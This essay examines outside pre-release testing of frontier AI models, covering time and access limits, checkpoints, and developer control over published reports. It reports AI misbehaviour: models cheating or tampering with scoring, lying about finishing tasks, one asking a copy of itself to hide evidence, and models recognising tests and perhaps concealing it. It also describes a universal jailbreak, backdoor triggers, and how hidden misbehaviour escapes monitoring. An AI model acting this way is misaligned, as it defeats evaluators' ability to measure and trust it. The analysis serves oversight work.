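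Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only obvious vulnerabilities, because they usually lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones, build a scaffold for the particular model or rerun tests that failed. A short window also makes other help from the developer less useful, since evaluators may not have time to read detailed documents about the model's training and safeguards.

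Limited time can also mean fewer attempts at each task, which matters most for tasks a model completes only occasionally. If a model can complete a difficult cyberattack one time in ten, there is about a 35% chance that ten attempts will all fail (0.9^10), and evaluators might conclude that the attack was beyond the model. In UK AISI's tests, Claude Opus 5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in 8 of 10 attempts. The 95% confidence interval for 8 successes in 10 attempts is about 49% to 94%, so the success rate is still quite uncertain even when most attempts succeed. The institute added that a larger budget for each attempt would probably have improved the model's performance.

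Limited testing time makes reassuring findings less reliable than alarming ones. If a model breaks into a test network on the first day, it has shown that it can, and a longer test wouldn't change that, but a model that fails for three days may only have needed more time. The length of a test therefore matters more to a checker when outsiders report finding no dangerous abilities than when they report finding some.

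A hurried test can overstate ability too. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it treated these attempts. Counting them as failures gave about 11.3 hours, discarding them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It did not blame a shortage of time, but someone, or an automated monitor, has to go through the runs to find the cheating, and an evaluator that skipped this step could have published the largest number.

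A long access window doesn't guarantee a thorough test, because evaluators don't always use the time they have. In 2025 METR tested several DeepSeek and Qwen models that were already public. It spent roughly one working day per model on elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can, and noted that a better scaffold might have improved performance considerably. No developer was waiting to launch these models, so the limit must have come from METR's own staff and priorities.

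### When a short window does less damage

Ten days may be enough for some tests, because an evaluator can run an existing set on a new model. Evaluators who return to the same developer's models do much of their work between releases, when no launch is imminent.

UK AISI reused earlier work when it tested Claude Opus 5. At least two of its three simulated networks already existed when the model arrived, and the institute had run Anthropic's earlier models on them, so it could compare the results directly. To make its misalignment scenarios more realistic, it used methods that came out of research with Anthropic and others and that it had already applied to Mythos 5. The contractors who attacked the safeguards used the same example tasks as they had for Fable 5. A week of testing with existing materials and methods probably produces much more than a week did in 2022, when OpenAI's outside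 experts were still working out what to look for in GPT-4.

Short tests have also turned up important problems. METR had access to o3 for two or three weeks and found that, in 5 of 24 runs of a programming task, the model tampered with the scoring to make its programs appear faster than they were.

The argument is weakest for a model that differs from its predecessors. o1-preview belonged to OpenAI's first series of models trained to reason at length before answering, and METR's scaffolds suited it badly. Ready-made tests also become less useful as models improve. The simulated company network that Opus 5 usually defeated no longer distinguishes the strongest models very well, and UK AISI has built a harder one with some basic defences. If evaluators discover only during the access window that their tests are too easy, they have to build new ones in the time left.

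A developer can partly make up for a short window by giving deeper access. For example, Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators can estimate a model's performance from fewer attempts if they can see the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. They also acknowledge that longer windows have drawbacks. The developer's staff have to support the evaluators for longer, and the release may be delayed. The model may also change so much in four weeks that the evaluators end up describing a version nobody will use, so a week with the final version may be more useful than a month with an early one.

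Testing and review can also continue after launch. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work it was given to do. METR saw an unredacted version of the report and published its review on 12 March, five weeks after Anthropic released the model on 5 February. METR was reviewing Anthropic's reasoning, not running new tests, but it got a closer look than UK AISI could have in its three working days. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI planned to run automated attacks on its safeguards continuously during deployment, and to reproduce and fix the weaknesses people reported.

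Testing after release can't inform the decision to release, and it leaves users exposed to whatever the earlier tests missed. It works best when the developer runs the model on its own servers, because the developer can then tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model once someone finds a problem. The developer can do neither for copies of the weights that people have downloaded, so only a test before release can keep a dangerous model of that kind out of circulation.

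## Which version was tested, with what access and for which risks

Outside testers may have plenty of time with a model but test a different version from the one people now use, or look for a different risk from the one people are worried about. The version, access and risks tested can vary from one tester to another even for a single model, as they did for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. The table lists the named outside testers whose work appears in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026).

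| Tester | Version | Risk | A main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Two pre-release checkpoints, with the filters for biological content off | Biology | At or near the top of all models on tests of expert knowledge |
| CAISI | A "representative launch checkpoint" and one that refused less | Biology | No broad increase in ability over a helpful-only version of GPT-5 |
| CAISI | The same | Hacking | Better than earlier GPT models |
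| Irregular | Not stated | Hacking | Solved 7 of 11 long attack scenarios |
| UK AISI | A "representative launch checkpoint" and one that refused less | Hacking | Completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 1 of 10 attempts |
| UK AISI | A version with safeguards, then an updated one with a configuration fault | Safeguards against hacking requests | A jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied |
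| Apollo Research | A "representative checkpoint of the final model" | Scheming and sabotage | Lied about finishing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples |

### Checkpoints and finished products

When a tester has only an early checkpoint, outsiders can't easily tell how much its differences from the released model matter. Anthropic tested several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 and found that some did better on tests related to biological and chemical weapons, while others did better on hacking or autonomy. It therefore counted the highest score that any snapshot reached, which an outside tester with only one snapshot can't do.

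When OpenAI calls a checkpoint "representative", that is its own judgement that the checkpoint differs little from the released model. SecureBio noted that the checkpoints it tested differed slightly from the released model, and it planned to rerun its tests on the released model and report any differences as needed. UK AISI ran its main tests of Opus 4.6 on an early snapshot and later confirmed to Anthropic that its conclusions appeared to hold for the final model, though readers know about this second check only from Anthropic. Such checks are fairly easy to do because the tests already exist.

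Testers sometimes need a version that differs from the product. UK AISI's checkpoint with fewer refusals was the right one for measuring how well GPT-5.5 can hack, but testing it couldn't show whether an ordinary user would get the same help.

A tester needs the final configuration to answer that question. GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking have several layers. OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly harmful requests. A fast classifier flags conversations about cybersecurity, and a second AI model examines them and blocks high-risk answers. OpenAI may also review, restrict or ban accounts that trigger enough warnings, and it gives vetted security professionals more freedom. Changing the settings of one filter changes the product users get, even if the underlying model stays the same.

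One name can also cover several products. GPT-5.5 Pro is the same model as GPT-5.5 with a setting that does more computation in parallel, and OpenAI generally treats safety results for GPT-5.5 as strong proxies for Pro's. But on one test of DNA design, Pro succeeded 16.5% of the time and the standard version 13.8%.

The name "GPT-5.6 Sol" has referred to two different models since 6 August 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for updates to ChatGPT, labels them "July" and "August". ChatGPT users got the August model for chat, while users of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, stayed on the July one. METR tested Sol in June, before the August model came out, so the statement "METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol" is true but could mislead someone using ChatGPT in September. OpenAI assessed the August model itself and put it in the same risk categories as its predecessor. The table of contents in OpenAI's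 July card has five entries for outside testing and the August one has none, so a checker would have to search the August chapters on biology and hacking for any sign of outside testing of the newer model.

### The GPT-5.5 safeguards

When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, its experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across a whole category of forbidden requests. The jailbreak got prohibited answers to all the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model uses tools over many steps.

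The model behind those safeguards solved 90.5% of UK AISI's expert-level hacking tasks within five attempts, compared with 71.4% for GPT-5.4, though the margins of error overlap. The network attack that it completed once in ten attempts would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. UK AISI judged that the model might be able to attack small, poorly defended company networks without human help once someone had given it initial access.

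OpenAI wrote that it then made several updates to the safeguards. But because of "a configuration issue in the version provided", UK AISI could not verify that the final configuration worked.

OpenAI also ran campaigns in which unnamed outside experts tried to get past the safeguards. It reported that later configurations resisted the experts' methods better, and that the launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from the campaigns.

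This is weaker evidence than it may seem. OpenAI's statement covers the jailbreaks from its own campaigns, but OpenAI didn't say that the launch configuration blocked the one UK AISI had found. The updates were very likely aimed at that jailbreak, but readers have to infer this. Blocking known attacks also doesn't show that the safeguards would stop a new one, and UK AISI had needed less than a working day to find an attack that worked on everything.

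Shakeel Hashim criticized OpenAI in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), published the week GPT-5.5 came out. He compared the release with Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview, which had similar hacking abilities. Anthropic had restricted access to its model, whereas OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 to the public and relied on safeguards to prevent people from using the dangerous abilities. The safety of the release therefore depended heavily on the safeguards, and Hashim wrote that the public had only "OpenAI's word" for how strong they were.

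Hashim objected that OpenAI, a private company, was "grading its own homework" on a matter of national security, and that no company has to act on what an outside tester finds. Hashim added that nothing would stop Anthropic from doing the same. Hashim did not argue that GPT-5.5 was dangerous, and allowed that the updated safeguards might be strong and that OpenAI could still catch misuse by monitoring requests and banning accounts.

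The criticism is right about the evidence. By the standard used for other claims, the fix is asserted only. The unnamed red-teamers' results don't change this, because the public knows them only from OpenAI. OpenAI did disclose both the jailbreak and the failed check, so readers of the relevant paragraph of the card won't be misled. But if OpenAI had advertised only that UK AISI had tested the model's safeguards before release, the claim would have been true but misleading.

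A corrected version and a little more time might have settled part of the question, because repeating a known attack should take much less time than inventing it. OpenAI gave no reason in the card for not waiting. A repeat test would have shown only whether that attack still worked, but that would still have been independent evidence. The title and summary of the AI Security Institute's post on GPT-5.5 cover the model's hacking abilities and don't mention the safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card has a section on UK AISI's safeguard testing, so the work continued, but on a later model.

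### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Two evaluators testing the same version for the same risk can differ in how much they can rule out, because one has more access to the model than the other. Charnock and colleagues sort model access into three kinds.

Black-box access, which is limited to inputs and outputs, can include useful extras such as a helpful-only version of the model, its written reasoning, and the ability to turn filters off. Testers can use the reasoning to tell whether a model failed a task because it couldn't do it or because it chose not to.

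Black-box testing is good at finding dangers but poor at ruling them out. Suppose a tester asks a model for dangerous instructions 300 times and it refuses every time. A model that complied 1% of the time would have about a 5% chance of producing this result (0.99^300), so the tester can be fairly confident that the true compliance rate is below 1%. To rule out a rate of one in 10,000 with the same confidence, the tester would need about 30,000 attempts. Both results apply only to the kinds of prompts the tester tried. A model might have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. If the trigger were a sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there would be 10^20 possibilities, too many for any tester to try.

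Grey-box access also gives the tester a limited view of the system's internals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, some of its internal activity, or the scores its safety filters give to a request. With the probabilities, the tester may not need the 30,000 attempts. The tester may also be allowed to fine-tune the model (train it further on the tester's own data). If a model still can't do a dangerous task after a skilled tester has trained it on examples, that is much better evidence of inability than a failure to do the task when asked.

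White-box access gives the tester everything, including the model's full internal activity and the filters themselves. The tester can change the internal activity and see what happens, or train the model towards any goal. The tester can therefore look for things the model doesn't reveal in its outputs, such as whether it has recognised that it is in a test. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the result of one such experiment, which Anthropic ran on its own model and an outsider with black-box access couldn't have run. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signs that the model had recognised a test, some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased modestly, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions.

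White-box access doesn't guarantee an answer, because researchers understand only part of what they find inside a model. According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had tested a closed model with white-box access by January 2026. The British and American institutes have had some grey-box access, including classifier scores and details of how the safeguards work. If a developer doesn't describe the access it gave, the safest assumption is that it was black-box.

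### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access for testers, which cover information and time as well as access to the model. They believe these levels match the different standards for "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice.

| Level | Model access | Information from the developer | Working days | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal, such as the system prompt and topics excluded from training | At least 20 | Minor updates and low-risk models |
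| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial, such as detailed methods for the developer's own tests | At least 20 | Models with significantly greater abilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports | More than 20 | Very large jumps in ability, or releases that depend on the outside result |

A label like "AL2" would be more informative than "external testing", but few real tests fit a single level. UK AISI had three working days with Opus 4.6, well short of AL1 on time, whatever else Anthropic provided. A developer that used these labels would need to give one for each column, because a single label could make a test with deep access but little time sound better than it was.

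The main objection to deeper access is the security risk. An evaluator who can see a model's output probabilities may be able to work out details of its design, which are trade secrets. Someone with white-box access might reconstruct parts of the model or even steal it. Leaked notes on how to defeat the safeguards would help criminals, and a dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only version to carry out a real attack. Evaluators who work for several developers could also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

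Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries handle similar risks. Developers can keep the model on their own servers and let evaluators examine it through a controlled interface. They can issue temporary accounts, record what each person does, and require the most sensitive work to be done on site. These measures seem adequate for most grey-box access, and developers have at various times offered many parts of that access, including fine-tuning and output probabilities. For this reason, Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is "clearly within reach".

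Their case is weaker for white-box access. They acknowledge that some of the tools that would let outsiders study a model without seeing its secrets are still too slow or awkward to use reliably at scale. Developers can also now point to the incident during UK AISI's cyber test in July 2026. The incident was a failure to contain AI agents, not a leak, but it gives developers a reason to ask how well an evaluator's systems work before handing over anything more powerful. On 1 October the institute published an update on its security changes and the work that remained.

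The other objection is that the developer's staff have to spend time setting up the controls and answering evaluators' questions, often in the busy weeks before a launch. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to manage each evaluation and adopting common standards, so that the two sides don't have to negotiate the terms every time. This would help, but secure access would still take work to build.

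### What a test for one danger leaves out

Tests described as "safety testing" are usually narrow. The outside evaluations listed in the contents of the GPT-5.5 card cover biology, hacking, the safeguards in those areas, and deliberate underperformance. A parent who wants to know how the model responds to a teenager who talks about self-harm will find only OpenAI's own results in the card. In simulated conversations designed to be difficult, 93.7% of GPT-5.5's responses complied with OpenAI's policy on self-harm, compared with 97.7% for GPT-5.4. Neither of the two governments that tested the model before release is reported to have looked at self-harm, though a parent who heard about their tests might feel reassured.

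The word "Safety" in both institutes' old names probably encourages the mistake. Their focus on national security is sensible, because they have expertise and secret information that other testers lack, but it leaves out most of the harms ordinary users are likely to meet.

Tests of the same danger can also measure different things. CAISI and SecureBio both examined GPT-5.5's biological abilities. CAISI compared it with a helpful-only version of GPT-5, in scenarios where the model assisted biology experts, and found no broad increase in abilities relevant to national security. SecureBio compared it with other leading models and with people, and found that it outscored all of SecureBio's human experts on tests of specialist knowledge. These findings can both be true, because GPT-5.5 could have been better than human experts on SecureBio's tests without being much more useful to experts in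 CAISI's scenarios than GPT-5 had been.

SecureBio also found that GPT-5.5 had stronger guardrails than OpenAI's previous leading model. It did not systematically test whether a determined user could get around them, so it remained unsure how well they would hold up. If a press release mentioned the stronger guardrails but not this limit, readers could easily conclude that SecureBio had done this testing.

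The simulated company network in UK AISI's hacking tests had no active defenders, and GPT-5.5 failed a separate simulation of an industrial control system. The institute's finding is therefore stronger evidence about weakly defended networks than about a bank or a power station.

A checker can avoid most of these mistakes by replacing "tested" with a description of what the tester measured. For example, "UK AISI tested GPT-5.5" could become "UK AISI measured how well a checkpoint of GPT-5.5 could break into simulated networks". If the developer hasn't published enough detail for such a description, the checker should record the risk as unstated.

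### Apollo's test of Claude Opus 4.6

A test can also end without a clear answer. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 and explained why in a statement it co-wrote for Anthropic's system card. Its preliminary tests had found no egregious misalignment, but the model's output often included remarks that it seemed to be in a test. A model that detects a test may behave well for that reason, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Apollo thought it would learn little without further, time-consuming experiments, and asked readers not to treat its work as evidence "for or against the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6".

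UK AISI faced the same problem with the same model but did report findings. It tested whether Opus 4.6 would sabotage AI safety research and found no cases. The model mentioned that it might be in an evaluation in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. But when UK AISI showed it two conversations and asked which was the test, it chose correctly 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and did better than either older model.

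Apollo often saw the model talk about tests, but UK AISI rarely did. They used different scenarios and may have had different checkpoints, and either could explain the discrepancy.

UK AISI listed the limits of its work alongside the results. The model might still sabotage research very rarely, or only when confident that nobody would catch it, and the institute had not tested for any other kind of misaligned behaviour. With these caveats, its findings are more useful to readers than no assessment at all, but people may repeat "no sabotage" and leave the caveats out. Apollo Research avoided this risk by declining to give a result, but someone could still misuse its name by presenting the fact that it tested Opus 4.6 before release as evidence that the model is safe.

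thezvi blamed a lack of time, arguing that three working days with an early snapshot allowed UK AISI to do only limited automated tests, and that Apollo hadn't been given long enough to reach an assessment. Apollo's statement partly supports this. It doesn't mention asking for more time, however, or Anthropic refusing it.

More time would help only if evaluators can build tests that models don't recognise. Séb Krier of Google DeepMind, quoted by thezvi, thinks models spot tests because the tests share recognisable wording and components, which suggests that better design could help. But such tests may be hard to build. In an experiment that UK AISI described in April 2026, an open-source AI agent in a sandbox (an isolated computer environment) identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its human operators was, despite the institute's initial countermeasures.

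Apollo sometimes gives an assessment even when a model notices that it is being tested. In one of its tests of GPT-5.5, which gave the model a reason to underperform, 52% of samples showed at least moderate signs that the model had recognised the situation. Apollo noted that this complicated the results, but still reported overall that it had found no evidence of substantially greater risk from scheming than with the earlier models it used for comparison.

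### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR had the right version of GPT-5.6 Sol and relatively broad access to it. OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning, and a guide to setting up its coding software for outside assessors. It also updated its answers to a METR questionnaire about risk. METR still couldn't measure the model's abilities reliably, because the model cheated on the tasks.

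METR's estimates of the time horizon were far apart, and each was very uncertain. When METR counted runs with cheating as failures, as it normally does, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 40 hours. When it excluded those runs, it had no data left for several of the longest tasks, and the interval ran from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any public model it had run on the same testing software. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it. METR noted that the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator might see a different rate.

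Despite all this, METR concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research were probably not far beyond those of other leading models, and that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. METR based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. The conclusion may well be right, but it depends partly on OpenAI's own figures. Someone who heard that METR had tested the model and reached this view would naturally assume that METR's measurements supported it.

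METR's tests also focused much more on the model's capabilities than on its alignment. On alignment, METR relied on its own observations and on incidents OpenAI had told it about, including one in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported these incidents. It reasoned that if OpenAI's monitoring could catch them, the monitoring would probably also catch something worse, such as systematic attempts to gain power.

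Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* was less reassuring. It cited Apollo's finding that Sol mentioned being in a test far less often than GPT-5.5 had. Sol may have been worse at recognising tests, or it may have recognised them without saying so, a possibility OpenAI raised in its own system card. In that case, its good behaviour in tests would be even harder to trust.

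METR's argument works best for misbehaviour that a model makes little effort to hide. OpenAI's monitoring caught misbehaviour of this kind, which is some evidence that the monitoring works, but the incidents OpenAI reported wouldn't include any that a model hid well. METR similarly wrote that it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It added that evaluators can't check for this in a traditional pre-release test, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

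## Who controls the published account of a test

OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before METR could publish it. METR disclosed this in a note at the top of the report. Other developers also review what outsiders write about their unreleased models.

The developer has a say in most of the steps between a test and its published account. Before giving a tester access, the developer usually asks it to sign a non-disclosure agreement, which limits what the tester can say later. After testing, the tester sends the developer a draft of the results. The developer may then correct mistakes, suggest different wording or remove passages before publication. Some agreements also let the developer stop publication. For the system card, the developer either quotes the tester or writes its own summary. If the agreement permits, the tester can publish a separate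 report, which often has more detail than the card.

### What the contracts allow

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with testers. It called them illustrative, so other contracts may differ. In one excerpt, testers keep the right to use their work for research and academic publication, provided that the use is noncommercial and reveals no confidential information, and that OpenAI has approved the text in writing.

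The definition of confidential information may restrict testers more than the approval clause does. It covers OpenAI's unreleased models, all their outputs, and any work a tester created or discovered by using them. A model counts as unreleased if it isn't public on the date the tester proposes to publish, so results for a version stop being confidential once OpenAI launches that version. But the definition also includes "versions and snapshots" of models. Testers often get an early checkpoint that the public never receives, and on a literal reading, their results could stay confidential long after the finished model comes out.

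Another excerpt is less restrictive: most information stops being confidential after two years, though trade secrets remain confidential, and researchers can publish non-commercial results from a publicly available version. One of the excerpts also makes the terms of the agreement confidential, so a tester may not be free to explain what it has agreed to.

### What four developers reported in 2025

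The Future of Life Institute compared the developers' publication terms in November 2025. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had replied to its survey. The institute cites no survey reply for Anthropic, so its entry for Anthropic probably comes from the company's public documents.

| Developer | Can testers publish independently? | Who writes the developer's account? | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, after company review and possible redaction | Anthropic provided its own summary of the key findings | Not stated |
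| OpenAI | Freely, for tests they run on the released model; after review and approval, for pre-release tests | OpenAI prints agreed excerpts or its own summary, and has the final say | Some private consultants paid, according to its July 2025 reply |
| Google DeepMind | Not stated | Google's staff | Pays testers for their time |
| xAI | Yes, after company review or possible redaction | Not stated | Not stated |

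OpenAI has the final say over its system cards, but it shows testers its summaries before release so that they can check the facts. This lets a tester object to errors, though not require OpenAI to include a finding.

Google DeepMind's external testers choose their own methods, then give Google their analyses, raw data and test materials. Google's experts rate how severe the harms are and write the reports. If a tester thought a finding was serious and Google rated it as minor, readers would probably never learn of the disagreement.

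The survey also offered developers a stricter option, committing in advance to reprint an independently written report in the model card without redactions. Future of Life Institute records from July 2025 show that OpenAI didn't choose it, while Zhipu AI chose it along with several looser options. Anthropic has since come close to this standard in places, for example by reproducing UK AISI's findings on Claude Opus 5 word for word.

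Both OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay at least some testers. OpenAI's rule that payment never depends on the results removes the most obvious temptation to favour the developer, but a tester that hopes for another contract still has a reason to stay on good terms. Working for free only partly solves this. METR tested Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement, but it needed Anthropic's permission to use the model and will need it again for the next one. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. An organisation that specialises in testing unreleased models will find it hard to avoid operational dependence.

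### Why developers want to review reports

OpenAI says it reviews testers' publications to protect confidential information and check the facts. Fact-checking also helps readers, since an outsider who has had a model for a week can easily misdescribe how it works. Anthropic says that some safety information would be useful to malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) notes that repeating a developer's tests in full may be impossible if the techniques depend on company secrets.

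METR largely accepts this. It wrote in its June 2026 report that developers should be able to share technical details without the tester passing them on, and that reviewing a report for accidental leaks is "very reasonable". Without a right of review, developers would probably share less, so testers would know less about the models.

These arguments justify a check by people who can recognise a trade secret or a security risk. They don't obviously explain why OpenAI's communications staff had to approve METR's report. Perhaps the staff only wanted to coordinate publication with the launch, but a communications team is also responsible for the company's public image.

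### How METR's disclosures have changed

METR has described the terms of its reviews in increasing detail. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR disclosed that it had seen both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so it could judge whether the missing passages mattered. In its March 2026 review of the equivalent report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR added an appendix on the review process and listed public and non-public evidence separately.

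Since then METR has usually put a note about its terms at the top. The table compares five of these notes, beginning with METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

| Date in 2026 | Subject | What the developer could do | What METR disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Risks from AI agents inside four companies | Redact | Except where noted, no other redacted information was important to the conclusions |
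| June | GPT-5.6 Sol | Approve or refuse the post | No changes to conclusions, takeaways or tone |
| 1 September | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Review and edit METR's summary | METR signed off the final text |
| 20 October | Misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report | Veto publication or redact any part | No redactions, and only minor changes |
| 5 November | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Redact any non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

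In a footnote to the June note, METR said it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would check the post for confidential material but would not try to approve METR's conclusions about risk. METR was also free to publish anything that depended only on public information. But OpenAI could legally block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR had judged the model's capabilities partly from benchmark scores OpenAI provided, so OpenAI may have had the right to block one of METR's main conclusions.

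The September note helps explain why Anthropic's system card describes METR's findings as "consistent with" the company's own assessment. The card also contains a fuller summary, which METR (2026) drafted and republished on its website. METR had ten business days with the model but ran only a few evaluations. It relied mainly on background knowledge and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. The two assessments were consistent partly because they drew on much of the same evidence.

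By November the terms had improved in one respect. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, and its notes no longer mentioned a veto. Yet the public could see less of the important evidence than before, partly because METR had deeper access and so saw more secrets that it had to leave out. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) has a table of the evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss, and some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted kept secret.

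### Whether an approved report confirms a claim

Applied strictly, the rule that a developer must not control the statement that confirms its claim would exclude most reports on pre-release tests, including METR's on GPT-5, which OpenAI reviewed before publication. A sceptic could argue for excluding them as follows:

1. A developer that can block or edit a report will remove anything that damages it.
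2. So an approved report contains only what the developer is willing to let people read.
3. A statement that the developer was willing to let people read is worth no more than the developer's own word.
4. So an approved report confirms nothing.

Developers sometimes face published criticism from their testers, even when they could have blocked it. In May 2026 METR (2026) published its view that an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic also allowed METR's critical review of 20 October to appear, although it could have vetoed it. A developer that blocks a report risks losing the tester, who may refuse to work with it again. However, these examples include only published reports, and a confidentiality agreement might prevent a tester from revealing that a developer had blocked one, so outsiders cannot tell how often this happens.

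The second premise is true, but it proves little if developers are willing to let people read criticism.

The argument fails at the third premise. A developer with a right of approval can delete true statements from a report but can't force the tester to publish false ones. For example, METR writes that it received a GPT-5 checkpoint on 10 July, and both organisations would have to be dishonest for that date to be invented. An approved report can therefore still confirm that the test took place, who ran it, when, and on which version.

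A developer's power to approve reports before publication does most of its harm by removing findings. Suppose testers write ten accurate reports on a developer's models, four of them critical, and the developer blocks three of the critical ones. Readers would see one critical report out of seven and conclude that about 14% of tests went badly, when the true figure is 40%, even though every report they read is accurate. The same thing can happen within a single report if the developer removes only the worst result.

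A checker should be more cautious about reassuring results in an approved report than about names and dates. A note on redactions helps a great deal, because readers then know that something is missing and whether it affected the conclusions, but it can't replace the evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. If experts could reasonably draw different conclusions from the same evidence, readers need to see that evidence to know how much the reported conclusions depended on the tester's judgement.

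The reply to the third premise also assumes that the tester would refuse to sign something false or badly misleading. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR is independent enough to be a check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of these employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

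The comparison with accountants is fair and is a good reason not to call METR an auditor in the legal sense. But METR doesn't seem afraid to criticise Anthropic in its published reviews. The ties could more plausibly affect things readers can't see, such as how hard METR argues over a redaction.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic periodically publishes a report on how likely its models are to cause catastrophic harm. The August 2026 edition runs to 186 pages and covers February to July, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blog's summary. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions, from "very low" to "low".

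Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports that rating by arguing that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to do harm without anyone noticing. It also argues that severe misalignment Anthropic doesn't know about is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model did misbehave.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but they thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would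 detect a higher risk if there were one.

METR's reason for agreeing affects how long its agreement will last. Confidence in a developer's safeguards might carry over to its next model, but confidence that a model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe has to be re-established each time the company builds a stronger one. If Anthropic advertised only that METR had agreed with its conclusion, that would be true but misleading, since most people would assume METR had found the evidence convincing.

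METR saw Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public version. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring, with no way to discover this.

The case also shows that a note about redactions may not cover everything a developer has withheld. Jurkovic and colleagues wrote that Anthropic had redacted nothing in their review, but Anthropic had already withheld the examples from the public version of its own report. METR could still tell readers in which direction the missing material had moved its judgement, which is probably the most useful thing a tester can disclose when it can't publish the evidence.

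METR also called the review relatively lightweight, based it solely on the internal report, and ran no tests of its own for it. A developer's statement that METR reviewed its risk report therefore does not mean that METR tested its models.

METR had much more information when it reviewed a different section of the same report. From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and time with researchers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

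Access to the private version also let METR check the wording of a public claim. In August, Anthropic stated publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private text, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate, but omitted how close that estimate was to two and how unsure Anthropic was whether the true figure was above or below it.

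Anthropic said its redactions in METR's November assessment removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended them for the same reason but acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. The explanation is plausible because the assessment studied how a company speeds up its research, and competitors would want to copy those methods. METR reported the explanation without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

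### Two accounts of the Mythos 5 incident

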